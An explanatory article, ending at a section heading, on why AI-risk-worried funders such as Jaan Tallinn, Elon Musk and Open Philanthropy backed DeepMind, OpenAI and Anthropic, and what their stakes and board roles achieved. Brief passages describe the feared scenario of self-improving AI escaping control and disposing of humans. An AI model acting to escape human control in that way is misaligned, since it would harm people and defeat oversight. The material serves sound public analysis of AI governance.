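# How AI-risk funders judged their stakes in DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

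## Who were these funders, and what did they hold in the labs?

Since about 2010, a handful of wealthy people who think advanced artificial intelligence could be catastrophic for humanity have also funded companies building it, including DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. All three are frontier labs, which train the most capable AI models of their time. DeepMind opened in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in San Francisco in 2015 as a non-profit. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was founded in 2021 by a group of former OpenAI staff. A funder's stake in a lab could be a block of shares or a grant that came with a role in running the lab.

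### The people and their money

Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who co-founded the file-sharing service Kazaa and then Skype, whose sale in 2009 made him rich. He later invested more than $100 million in more than 100 start-ups, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, which draws on a 2023 interview with him. Accounts differ on how his worry about AI began. Kahn (2020), in *He’s worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, traced it to his experience as an early investor in DeepMind. Semafor traced it to a four-hour conversation in a San Francisco airport restaurant in March 2009 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest people to argue that AI could kill everyone. DeepMind did not yet exist then, so if Semafor is right, as the detail of time and place suggests, Tallinn already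 feared the technology when he invested in it. He also co-founded two organisations that study or campaign on such dangers, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University and the Future of Life Institute.

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, give most of their money through a foundation, Good Ventures, on the advice of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. Holden Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy in 2017, when it recommended a grant to OpenAI. On its page about the grant, Open Philanthropy (2017) disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and lived in the same house as her brother Dario, then an OpenAI researcher. By 2021 the Amodei siblings were running Anthropic. Moskovitz and Tuna's later investment in Anthropic was their own, separate from the grant Open Philanthropy had recommended to OpenAI.

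Elon Musk, of Tesla and SpaceX, backed DeepMind and then helped start OpenAI. Sam Bankman-Fried ran FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that later went bankrupt, and led Anthropic's second large funding round. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, lists him, Moskovitz and Tallinn as three of effective altruism's largest funders historically. Effective altruists use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and many of them rank AI among the most serious risks people could work on. The last funder, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, is a grantmaker since renamed Polaris Ventures, and is by far the least visible of the group.

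### What they were afraid of

Tallinn explained the fear most plainly on the podcast Manifold in 2026. If AI systems could build their own infrastructure and improve themselves without help, they would no longer need people, who might be too slow to be useful to them. Humans have driven many other species extinct, and Tallinn expects a self-sufficient AI to be about as bad for humans as humans were for those species, even if it doesn't hate anyone.

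Musk seems to have picked up a similar idea from Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder. Isaacson (2023), in *The control key*, described the two men talking in the canteen of Musk's rocket factory. Musk said a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness if a war or an asteroid destroyed civilisation on Earth. Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of threats, because machines might surpass people and decide to dispose of them. Musk was silent for almost a minute, and soon afterwards he invested in DeepMind.

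Open Philanthropy took a much milder view in 2017. It expected AI progress to be good for society overall, but worried about accidents and deliberate misuse. OpenAI's founders had another concern, which Michigan Public (2026) summarised as the danger of any one person or for-profit company controlling AI.

Funding a second lab makes sense for someone who mainly fears a monopoly on AI. It is harder to justify for someone who thinks AI may escape everybody's control, because each new lab is another place where that could happen.

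### The dilemma

Tallinn said he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". A lab will take money from someone, and a funder who is worried about AI risk may get a hearing when the lab makes dangerous decisions and can put any profit into safety research. But the lab spends the money mostly on computing power and researchers. When Anthropic (2021) announced its $124 million Series A (a start-up's first large round of investment), it said it would use the money for computationally intensive research on large AI systems that people could steer and interpret. The safety work in that plan required large models, so a funder could hardly pay for it without also paying for the models.

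Tallinn says he saw this at the time. He told Semafor that he was of two minds about Anthropic. He welcomed a lab that cared about safety, but "this is proliferation", since one more competitor might speed everyone up. This harm is usually called acceleration, meaning that powerful AI arrives sooner than it otherwise would, leaving less time to make it safe. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) gives the worry some support. It opened with the judgement that the generative AI boom might not have arrived so quickly without the two companies' rivalry. But this counts against Anthropic's first investors only if the company would have started later, or smaller, without them.

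The effect of an investment depends largely on what would have happened without it. If other investors were eager to fund the lab, a worried funder's money did little to speed it up, but the founders also had little reason to give that funder much say. This complicates the funder's defence, because the less harm the money did, the less influence it was likely to buy. The exception is if the founders wanted this particular kind of investor for reasons other than the money. A funder who doesn't know which of these holds faces what people in the field call sign uncertainty, which means not knowing whether an action does more good than harm.

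### What a stake lets its holder do

A grant gives the funder no ownership. The funder's influence comes from any conditions agreed at the start and, after that, from the recipient's hope of another grant. Open Philanthropy was to give OpenAI $10 million a year for three years, with a fuller review before any renewal. That gave it some leverage, but probably not much, because OpenAI had other significant sources of revenue, as Open Philanthropy pointed out.

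A board seat carries a vote on the largest decisions an organisation makes, including who runs it. In a non-profit, which has no shareholders, there may be nobody above the directors. But a director owes loyalty to the organisation and its mission, and cannot simply carry out the wishes of the funder who arranged the seat. A board observer attends the same meetings without a vote. Observers learn things early and can argue, but they cannot overrule directors who disagree.

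Shares give their owner a claim on the company's value. Voting shares also let the owner vote on directors and other stockholder matters, in proportion to the size of the holding, so a small investor will almost never decide a vote alone. Non-voting shares carry only the financial claim.

How far money and control can drift apart is clear from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing. It describes these classes of share, among others:

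- Class A, the shares on sale to the public, with one vote each.
- Class N, identical except for conversion rights and the lack of a vote, which mostly belongs to strategic business partners.
- Class F, a single share for a company that the co-founders own. It has 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters and no financial value.
- Class T, also without financial value, through which the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial interest in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the directors.

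Someone who owned every Class A share could therefore lose a stockholder vote to the holder of one share that pays nothing, and could not choose most of the board. These are the terms at the 2026 listing. The 2021 investors bought in under earlier terms, but the size of their stakes was also a poor guide to their power.

### The stakes

The table lists what each funder put in and what role came with it. Several of the amounts have never been made public. Anthropic's announcements of its first two rounds name the investors but give only the total for each round.

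| Funder | Lab | Year | Amount | Form of stake | Governance role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | DeepMind | Before the 2014 sale to Google | Not disclosed | Shares, about 1% of the company | Director |
| Elon Musk | DeepMind | Before the 2014 sale to Google | $5 million, according to Isaacson | Shares | None known |
| Elon Musk | OpenAI | 2015–2017 | $38 million | Donations | Co-founder; on the board until 2018 |
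| Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | 2017 | $30 million over three years | Grant | Board seat for Karnofsky, with joint oversight of safety and governance |
| Jaan Tallinn | OpenAI | – | Nothing | Offer to fund safety research; no money followed | None |
| Jaan Tallinn | Anthropic | 2021, again in 2022 | Not disclosed | Shares; led the $124 million Series A | Took no seat; argued for a director he trusted |
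| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Anthropic | 2021 | Not disclosed | Shares | Board observer (Moskovitz) |
| Center for Emerging Risk Research | Anthropic | 2021, again in 2022 | Not disclosed | Shares | None known |
| FTX (Sam Bankman-Fried) | Anthropic | 2022 | $500 million | Non-voting shares, about 8% of the company | None known |

The table's $5 million figure for Musk's DeepMind investment comes from Isaacson's account; Business Insider's earlier *The CEO of Google DeepMind plans to buy a Tesla 3* called the investment undisclosed. The dates of Musk's gifts to OpenAI come from Deseret News (2026). In 2020, Kahn listed Tallinn as an early backer of OpenAI. The table instead follows Semafor's later and more detailed account, which reported that he offered to support OpenAI's safety research and regularly met Dario Amodei and others there, but in the end put no money in.

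Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* gives the price and size (8%) of FTX's stake and dates the purchase to 2021. The money was part of the $580 million Series B, which Anthropic announced about a year after the Series A, so 2022 is the better date. The Series A total is only an upper limit on what Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested in that round, because Eric Schmidt, James McClave and others also took part.

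The amount each funder put in had little relation to the role it got. FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic, more than the whole Series A and both sets of gifts to OpenAI combined, but got no vote. Open Philanthropy got a seat on OpenAI's board for its executive director with a $30 million grant, though it received no shares.

### Four kinds of second thoughts

These funders have said and done at least four different things, which do not imply one another. Not all of them express remorse, although Semafor's headline on Tallinn ended "but he thinks he failed". For example, a funder who believes that Anthropic would have found the same money elsewhere can demand that every lab stop training immediately without regretting the 2021 investment.

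*Regretting the decision* means thinking that one should not have given or invested. It is the hardest of the four to justify, because the funder has to believe that things would have gone better without the money, not just that they went badly. Tallinn's remark to Semafor that "Plan A failed" doesn't express this kind of regret, since a plan can fail and still have been worth trying. Musk came closer in his 2024 lawsuit, which accused OpenAI's leaders of manipulating him into giving $38 million, according to ARY News' *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI*. He presumably means that he would otherwise have kept his money. The jury found against him in May 2026.

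*Disappointment with the lab* means disapproving of how the company behaved, whether or not backing it was a mistake. In 2023 Tallinn was disappointed that Anthropic and other labs he had funded would not sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause. In the interview where he said this, he also called Anthropic far more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen. Moskovitz fell out with OpenAI's leaders as it became more of a business, according to a New York Times story that Jacobine (2026) quotes at length in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*.

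*Changing one's policy* means deciding what to do next, such as whether to sell the stake, refuse the next lab that asks, or give the proceeds away. Such a change is visible more in what funders do than in what they say. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling it. The transfer does not show whether they would make the same investment again.

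*Calling for AI development to stop* is a demand on every lab, regardless of who funded it. In December 2026, Tallinn told the BBC that "that process needs to stop", referring to AI training (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*). *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (Daily Baltic, 2026) adds that he wanted a moratorium on training models further, while people could keep using existing ones. Moskovitz had asked for less a few weeks earlier, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, when he said he wanted Anthropic and the other frontier labs to slow down and stop racing.

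## What did the early DeepMind investors want, and what did they get?

### How Tallinn came to DeepMind

According to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, Tallinn began to worry about AI in 2007, when he came across Yudkowsky's essay "Staring into the Singularity". In it, Yudkowsky predicted that machines more intelligent than people would end human civilisation in less than thirty years. Tallinn told Manifold in April 2026 that he kept reading while he was still at Skype. Yudkowsky had written about a thousand essays, so Tallinn built software to sort them by date and cut off each comment thread where Yudkowsky stopped replying. He eventually sent Yudkowsky a cold email, and after they met in 2009, he was convinced that AI risk would be the most important topic in the world.

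He has known Demis Hassabis only since about 2011, so Kahn is almost certainly wrong that the investment came before the fear.

Yudkowsky also helped DeepMind find its first investor. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* describes Hassabis speaking at a conference on San Francisco Bay in August 2010 about building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical program as capable as a person in every area. According to *Book Review*, a Millicosm blog post about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Hassabis and his co-founder Shane Legg had come to America to look for capital at the Singularity Summit, a convention for people who expected machines to overtake humans. Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to the venture investor Peter Thiel, who put in the first money.

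Tallinn invested later. The forum post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* gave the impression that he had been there from the start, which he called "moderately misleading". His investment fund skipped the Series A, joined the Series B and C, and ended up with about 1% of the company. It therefore invested sometime between about 2011 and the sale to Google in January 2014. He has not disclosed what he paid. LittleSis, a database of influential people, puts the sale price at more than $400 million, and the blog tianpan.co (2026) puts it at $650 million, so a 1% stake would have been worth roughly $4 million to $6.5 million.

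Tallinn also joined DeepMind's board. The Singapore Conference on AI's short biography, *Jaan Tallinn*, calls him a former "investor director", which in a British start-up usually means a director the investors have a right to appoint. A 1% holding would not normally entitle an investor to a seat by itself, so either the other investors were happy for Tallinn to represent them or the founders wanted him there.

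### "Money that doesn't care"

Tallinn has explained his reasoning in two interviews, the one with Semafor in 2023 and an earlier appearance on Manifold, recorded after that year's open letter calling for a pause. Put together, it goes like this:

1. A promising AI lab will find investors whatever worried people do.
2. If the lab is selling a fixed number of shares, each one that a worried investor buys is one that an indifferent investor cannot.
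3. An investor has a voice in the company, and can use it when the company faces a dangerous decision.
4. The investor must stay small, so that the money doesn't make the lab move faster.

Tallinn called the last of these his main constraint. He said he was "always like a small investor", which is true of DeepMind but hard to reconcile with his having led Anthropic's first round.

Both interviews took place about a decade after he invested in DeepMind. In them he describes a general policy towards AI companies, which he may not have worked out by 2011. When Manifold asked him in 2026 how his strategy had changed, he said that at first it was almost entirely to support a few niche groups and make the subject respectable, especially in universities. He also said those years were fascinating, partly because he got to take part in "crazy-sounding startups" that were making surprising progress.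 Curiosity may well have played as large a part in his decision to invest as any theory of displacement.

The second step works only if shares are scarce. If a company is struggling to fill a round, a new investor's money adds to the total and pushes nobody out. DeepMind seems to have been closer to that position. *Book review*, a post about Mallaby's book on the forum LessWrong, reports that Thiel refused to invest further in late 2012, when he found the company too expensive and too mainstream, and that money became uncomfortably tight before the sale. Tallinn's fund was buying in the later rounds, so its money may well have helped DeepMind grow. A 1% stake can't have helped much, but it can't have kept many indifferent investors out either, since other people still owned 99% of the company. The case for the investment therefore rests mostly on the third step, the voice.

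### What Musk was after

Musk mainly wanted information. In a CNBC interview in June 2014, he said he had invested in DeepMind to keep an eye on AI, which he thought could be dangerous, and not for the return. In Isaacson's account, which gives the same motive, Hassabis warned Musk before he invested. Kahn's article reverses the order for Musk too, putting the investment before the warning.

Keeping watch is a more modest aim than Tallinn's, and a small shareholder can do it without a vote if the founders will talk to him. By that standard Musk's investment succeeded, and his talking about it also had consequences.

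### The sale to Google

In 2012 a program called AlexNet showed how well neural networks could recognise images, and technology companies began competing for the few people who knew how to build them. DeepMind had to match the salaries they offered. According to the Millicosm *Book Review*, Hassabis was spending half his time in California looking for money, hated it, and decided he would have to sell the company.

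Musk drew Google's attention to DeepMind by bragging about his small stake to Larry Page, Google's co-founder. Musk then tried to buy the company himself, and Facebook offered more than Google did. According to the LessWrong *Book review*, Hassabis turned Facebook down because Mark Zuckerberg couldn't see that AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. The review also says he chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power, and it was doubtful that Musk could raise the money to match that without Thiel.

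Much of this is Hassabis's own recollection. Mallaby talked with him for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. As a founder who sold his company, Hassabis has some reason to remember choosing the buyer on principle.

When Google bought the whole company, the earlier investors received money for their shares and lost any claim to a board seat. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's page *Jaan Tallinn* lists him as "a former investor in and director of" DeepMind. He had a formal say in the company for about three years at most. That ended before DeepMind built AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, or AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and long before it trained large language models.

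The LessWrong *Book review* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic later showed that an independent lab could raise enough money, though with difficulty. Tallinn could hardly have kept DeepMind independent on his own. Kahn cites an estimate that Tallinn's entire fortune was $900 million in 2019, and an independent DeepMind would have needed large sums for computing every year. A group of safety-minded investors might have managed it, but only by becoming the kind of major backers that Tallinn's fourth step rules out. His rule kept him from accelerating DeepMind much, but it also meant that he had little to offer when the company needed an alternative to Google.

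### The ethics board

Hassabis didn't fully trust Google with what might become the most powerful technology in history, so he bargained for autonomy as well as money. He was to get an oversight committee, often called the ethics board, to make sure Google used DeepMind's AI safely and ethically. Mustafa Suleyman, the third co-founder, was the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for it.

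Hassabis invited Musk to join the committee, partly to smooth things over after the failed bid. Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans at the committee's one well-documented meeting, held at SpaceX in 2015. Before the end of that year, both were backing a rival lab, OpenAI. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong *Book review*, Mallaby writes that they "used what they had heard to double-cross" Hassabis. That is Hassabis's side of the story, and Musk would presumably say he was protecting the world from a Google monopoly.

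There is no public sign that the committee ever blocked or changed a Google decision. The committee no longer exists, and the Millicosm *Book Review* calls the whole plan "a complete failure".

DeepMind's leaders kept seeking more independence by other means. They spent years negotiating with Google for a separate legal structure, and relations between Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, were tense around 2017. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. In 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google instead merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group. Hassabis ran the merged unit until August 2026, when he gave up the title of chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. DeepMind no longer has its own chief executive. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*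 that Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations as a senior vice president who answers to Pichai.

### How much of this was the investors' doing?

Accounts of the negotiation with Google credit the founders with winning the ethics board, though it seems the best candidate for something that worried investors achieved. The founders had their own reasons for wanting it. Legg already belonged to Yudkowsky's circle when DeepMind began, and Suleyman cared more generally about the social effects of technology. They would probably have asked Google for much the same thing without Tallinn. He may have encouraged them as a director, but we would need board minutes or a founder's account to show that he made a difference.

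Musk had a clearer effect on the sale, though not the one he wanted. If he had kept quiet, Google might have noticed DeepMind later, or Facebook might have bought it. DeepMind would still have been short of money while the largest technology firms were hunting for AI researchers, so one of them would probably have bought it anyway. Musk's failed bid is also a fair test of how much influence a small stake gives, since he was a rich shareholder who strongly opposed Google's purchase and still could not stop it.

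That leaves Tallinn's private conversations, for which the only evidence is his own memory. He told Manifold in 2026 that he was on pretty good terms with the leaders of the top AI companies and had a lot of respect for Hassabis, but he doubted that he could push any lab into a step it opposed. His access to Hassabis has outlasted his shares by more than a decade. The investment may have gained him that access, but he evidently didn't need to remain an owner to keep it, and someone with his standing in the field might have had it without investing.

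Tallinn also said that Hassabis planned for a while to have DeepMind build a comfortable lead, then stop at some point and use that lead to make AI safe. Mallaby's book describes a similar hope of gathering the best researchers into a single project like the Manhattan Project. If Tallinn knew of the plan when he invested, it gave him a better reason to back DeepMind than displacement did, because a careful lab with no close rivals could slow down without losing its lead. He said the plan stopped working once OpenAI existed, followed by Anthropic and xAI. Musk and Tallinn, who had both backed DeepMind out of concern about AI, helped create these competitors. Musk co-founded OpenAI and later started xAI, and Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round.

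## Why did Open Philanthropy give OpenAI $30 million in 2017?

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy to ask about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy responded with a different proposal, which it published in March 2017. It would give OpenAI $10 million a year for three years as general support, which OpenAI could spend on any of its work. Holden Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance.

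Most of OpenAI's work at the time aimed to advance the state of the art in AI, and the published terms did not require it to spend more on safety. Open Philanthropy thought the money would probably do some good by itself, but by its own account the case for the grant depended mostly on the board seat. It wrote that the case "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership", above all the chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. Good Ventures gave the same reason in its own record of the grant.

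### The case for getting close to a lab

Open Philanthropy wanted a close relationship with at least one company or non-profit that was explicitly trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The organisation also had to be advancing the field and employing top researchers. Open Philanthropy expected that people would need such organisations to do good technical work on safety, especially if industry kept gaining on academia. A leading lab could also make concern about AI risk more respectable, and would have a say in policy if transformative AI seemed close. Open Philanthropy also hoped to learn about the field and get to know the people in it.

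Open Philanthropy named OpenAI and DeepMind as the two best fits, with a smaller company, Vicarious, as a possible third. It listed three points in OpenAI's favour: shared values, different starting assumptions that might lead to useful arguments, and offices in the same city.

Karnofsky gave a more practical reason in a talk in New York that May. GiveWell (2017), the charity evaluator he had co-founded and from which Open Philanthropy grew, published the transcript. Google owned DeepMind, and a foundation couldn't fund Google's labs to work on safety. OpenAI was "basically an industry non-profit", so it could accept a grant and offer a board seat. This was probably the deciding reason, since none of the other reasons would have got Karnofsky onto a board at Google.

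He planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He expected to argue for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, as far as there was promising work to do, and also for serious analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy hoped to improve OpenAI's links with groups such as the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. In New York he added that he wanted AI researchers to find safety as interesting and prestigious as the work they already did.

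None of this would have restrained OpenAI much. Karnofsky didn't name any kind of research he wanted it to avoid or any point at which it should slow down, and basic research could easily make AI more capable. The list was preliminary, but it is consistent with him hoping to persuade his colleagues and not expecting to have to stop them.

### Why so much?

Open Philanthropy expected the size of the grant to surprise people, and said it would be "prohibitively difficult" to explain its full thinking. One reason it gave was that it was willing to spend a lot on a small chance of a very large effect, an approach it calls hits-based giving. Karnofsky compares this to venture capital, where one great success can pay for nine failures. At a San Francisco event in June, he called the OpenAI grant "a big risky swing" (transcript in GiveWell, 2017).

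Open Philanthropy also thought its work on AI would matter most if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and in that case OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that worked only on reducing risk. Since nobody can plan well for events more than ten years away, it wanted to be able to react to many possible futures rather than bet on one line of research. It usually avoids providing too much of any one organisation's money, and it was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's budget.

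These are decent reasons to value a close relationship with OpenAI highly. They don't explain why the relationship had to cost $30 million, or show whether Karnofsky could have had the board seat for $3 million or for nothing.

### The disagreement over sharing AI

When OpenAI launched, it stressed distributing AI as widely as possible. Open Philanthropy thought this might reduce risk, or might increase it if labs needed to keep some breakthroughs secret to prevent accidents and misuse.

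Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), one of the sources Open Philanthropy listed, argues that whether AI should be open depends on how it develops. If AI improves slowly and people can control it, many groups will end up with roughly equal systems, and sharing stops any one of them from gaining too much power. If AI leaps from below human ability to far above it, which the blog calls a "hard takeoff", keeping control is the more urgent problem, and openness lets the most careless person reach that level first.

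By 2017 OpenAI had published material closer to the cautious view, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement between them. It expected new disagreements to arise, and counted the difference in outlook in the grant's favour because it would make for productive discussion. That may well be true when two organisations meet to exchange ideas, but a board eventually has to settle its disagreements by a vote that one side loses.

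### How Open Philanthropy meant to judge the grant

Open Philanthropy planned an informal review every year and a deeper one after three years, when it would consider renewal. Its main questions for follow-up were:

- Had the partnership changed anything concrete in what OpenAI did, or in what Open Philanthropy thought?
- Was OpenAI still one of the few leading AI groups, in talent and in its chances of making progress towards transformative AI?
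- How far did Open Philanthropy and OpenAI's leaders agree on the main issues of AI risk?

Renewal would depend on whether OpenAI seemed to be "a significant positive force" for reducing the risks, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping it to become one. Because either condition was enough, Open Philanthropy could renew its support for a lab that was doing harm, provided that its involvement was making the lab better. This follows from the idea of buying influence, but it also means that bad behaviour by OpenAI could become a reason for Open Philanthropy to stay involved.

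The follow-up questions were not very demanding either. Almost any partnership would change Open Philanthropy's thinking, and a lab could pass the second test by racing ahead. None of the questions covered whether the grant had made powerful AI arrive sooner. Karnofsky told the San Francisco audience that his staff normally attached probabilities to measurable predictions when they proposed a grant, so they could score themselves later. He had said in New York that most of these predictions stayed private, and the OpenAI grant page contains none.

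### What did OpenAI get out of it?

Some people had called Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board cheap, since $30 million was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged. Benjamin Ross Hoffman, a former GiveWell employee who published three critical essays in April 2017, argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017) that the low price was a reason to worry. He reasoned that if the money meant little to OpenAI, it must have been getting something else for the seat, and he thought this was Open Philanthropy's endorsement of OpenAI as a safety organisation.

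In the comments, he wrote that if the grant materially expanded OpenAI, Open Philanthropy was helping to scale up a lab that he thought made AI more dangerous. If it didn't, Open Philanthropy was lending OpenAI its reputation. Someone deciding a year later where to put resources for AI safety would see OpenAI among its grantees and take that as a recommendation. If Open Philanthropy also funded the other safety groups and nobody openly criticised OpenAI, that person would assume there was a consensus in OpenAI's favour.

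The blogger Aceso Under Glass, who disclosed a friendship with the person who most strongly linked the two organisations, asked for evidence that OpenAI needed anyone's endorsement, since it already had famous founders and was hiring the people it wanted. The blogger suggested that OpenAI might have given Karnofsky a board seat for free, and charged for it only to have an excuse for turning others away, or that Open Philanthropy might have wanted to spend $30 million on AI and found nobody else who could absorb that much. Hoffman thought the first suggestion was mostly right and fitted his own account. The second would contradict Open Philanthropy's statement that it was paying for a partnership. Another commenter pointed out that the $1 billion pledged to OpenAI was not the same as money it already had.

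Moskovitz later recalled the negotiations in a forum thread, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*. By his account, Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, was inviting Open Philanthropy to join in, with "no worries if not", rather than selling a seat to close a deal. This supports Hoffman's premise that OpenAI could do without the money, but not his description of the arrangement as a trade. Hoffman's worry about endorsement still applies, because an invited partner lends its name just as much as a paying one.

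Open Philanthropy hoped that a respected lab would lend its reputation to the unfashionable subject of AI safety, though reputation could flow in both directions at once. Jeffrey Ladish, another commenter, thought that machine-learning researchers would listen to safety arguments from people who had advanced their field, and that groups doing only safety research couldn't earn that kind of credibility. Sarah Constantin feared that this success might lead young researchers to conclude that AI safety was just ordinary machine learning, when she thought it would require entirely new fields of mathematics or computer science.

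### Was it really larger than all the other grants combined?

Hoffman also wrote that, by his count, the grant exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, another of the three essays, lists four recipients whose recent grants totaled less than OpenAI's: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Hoffman gave no amounts and didn't say whether he had counted any other grants, but he was very likely right. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the grant was much larger than its others in the area. MIRI had received $500,000, a sixtieth of OpenAI's grant. Open Philanthropy had been giving on a large scale only since 2016, so the list of other grants can't have been long.

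The comparison is also less striking than it sounds because the list is short. Aceso Under Glass added that the MIRI grant, though small, covered a much larger share of MIRI's budget.

Readers of the LessWrong copy of *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* argued about whether such a gap made sense. One defended it by arguing that MIRI mostly employed mathematicians, who cost less than the machine-learning researchers OpenAI had to hire. Another quoted Open Philanthropy's judgment, in its write-up of the MIRI grant, that MIRI's research agenda had "little potential" to reduce the risks compared with other directions Open Philanthropy might support. That judgment explains the small grant to MIRI but not the size of the grant to OpenAI. As Hoffman replied, Open Philanthropy had said that it was buying influence, so the cost of hiring researchers was irrelevant.

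### Housemates and advisers

Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario and Paul Christiano. It also disclosed that both men, who were OpenAI researchers, were its technical advisers. Christiano has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

The advisory role is at least as awkward as the shared house. Open Philanthropy identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading candidates "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors", at least two of whom worked for one of the two organizations. Karnofsky told the San Francisco audience that he and Cari Tuna gave final approval to Open Philanthropy's grants, and the disclosure mentions no recusal. He discussed the pros and cons with outsiders, including MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, but didn't say what they advised.

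Constantin wrote of the grant, "From the outside, this looks like nepotism." She later explained that she didn't object to funders finding candidates through friends, as long as they then evaluated them by some impersonal standard, which she thought Open Philanthropy hadn't done here. Aceso Under Glass answered that grants were not prizes in a fair competition, and that the other major labs couldn't take donations anyway. This is a good answer to the complaint that Open Philanthropy should have chosen another lab, but it doesn't show that an impartial reviewer would have made the grant at all.

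Hoffman, in *Effective Altruism is self-recommending*, wrote that nepotism was "not my central objection". People with similar values often become friends, and the ties bothered him mainly because he saw no clear, specific case for the grant. He mainly objected that Open Philanthropy claimed to know better than OpenAI's founders without a record of results to justify the claim. He also thought the board seat was inconsistent with a footnote on the grant page, where Open Philanthropy worried that a dominant funder might give "distortive guidance". He read the footnote too broadly, since it concerned funders that supply most of an organisation's money.

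He had a stronger point when he asked why the seat should go to Karnofsky and not to someone who had studied the problem for longer, such as Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom or the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A reader asked Karnofsky about this on Open Philanthropy's blog. Karnofsky replied that they had considered people from outside and that he was consulting such experts "pretty heavily", but he declined to explain the final choice.

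### Would it start a race?

The broadest objection was to OpenAI itself. Hoffman argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that a close rival would deprive DeepMind of the comfortable lead that let it stop and check its work. Each lab would trust itself more than the other and fear that the other was about to release something unsafe, so both would hurry. Publishing the research would bring in more competitors, some less careful. He added that if neither lab was on the path to superintelligence, which he thought more likely, OpenAI would still draw money, talent and Karnofsky's time away from work on the real problem.

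Several people replied that the race didn't depend on OpenAI. Google Brain, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu all had large research groups, and Andrew Schreiber argued that DeepMind's AlphaGo had done far more to increase competition in Asia. Christiano, speaking for himself, accepted that more groups generally make coordination harder, but thought Hoffman had exaggerated the effect. He asked what Hoffman would do in Musk's place if he believed Google was likely to act destructively. Christiano thought a new lab more committed to good outcomes might improve coordination, so the main question for him was whether OpenAI had that commitment. He also conceded that OpenAI was "not investing much in alignment" at the time, which left Karnofsky plenty to improve but also meant unrestricted money would mostly pay for other things.

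In June, someone in San Francisco asked Karnofsky whether OpenAI might contribute directly to a bad outcome. He said he had concerns, and that the aim was less to speed OpenAI up than to have "the shape of this organization" partly reflect Open Philanthropy's input. He also rejected the idea that safety research was in a race with research that makes AI more powerful. He said safety work would become easier as powerful AI came closer, and he doubted the value of ten years of pure safety research before any progress in AI itself. He thought the most useful thing to do for now was to build a community of people used to thinking about the problem.

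If he was right, losing a year early on would do little harm. But Hoffman was worried about the end, when two closely matched labs might skip their checks. Karnofsky expected safety research to become most productive at that stage, so his argument makes a late race look worse. The grant added little to this danger, since OpenAI already existed, but a funder hoping to reduce the danger would have wanted a director who could get OpenAI to wait for a rival or cooperate with one. Karnofsky's published list of aims didn't include getting OpenAI to do either.

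OpenAI and DeepMind showed some early signs of cooperation. That June, their researchers jointly published a method for teaching an AI a goal that is hard to define. A person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip. The robot learned to do a backflip from many such choices. Aceso Under Glass posted the paper under Hoffman's essay in reply to his fear of an arms race. Karnofsky had praised the work in New York a few weeks earlier, but told the audience that Open Philanthropy hadn't funded it.

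## What did the OpenAI board seat do, and how was it lost?

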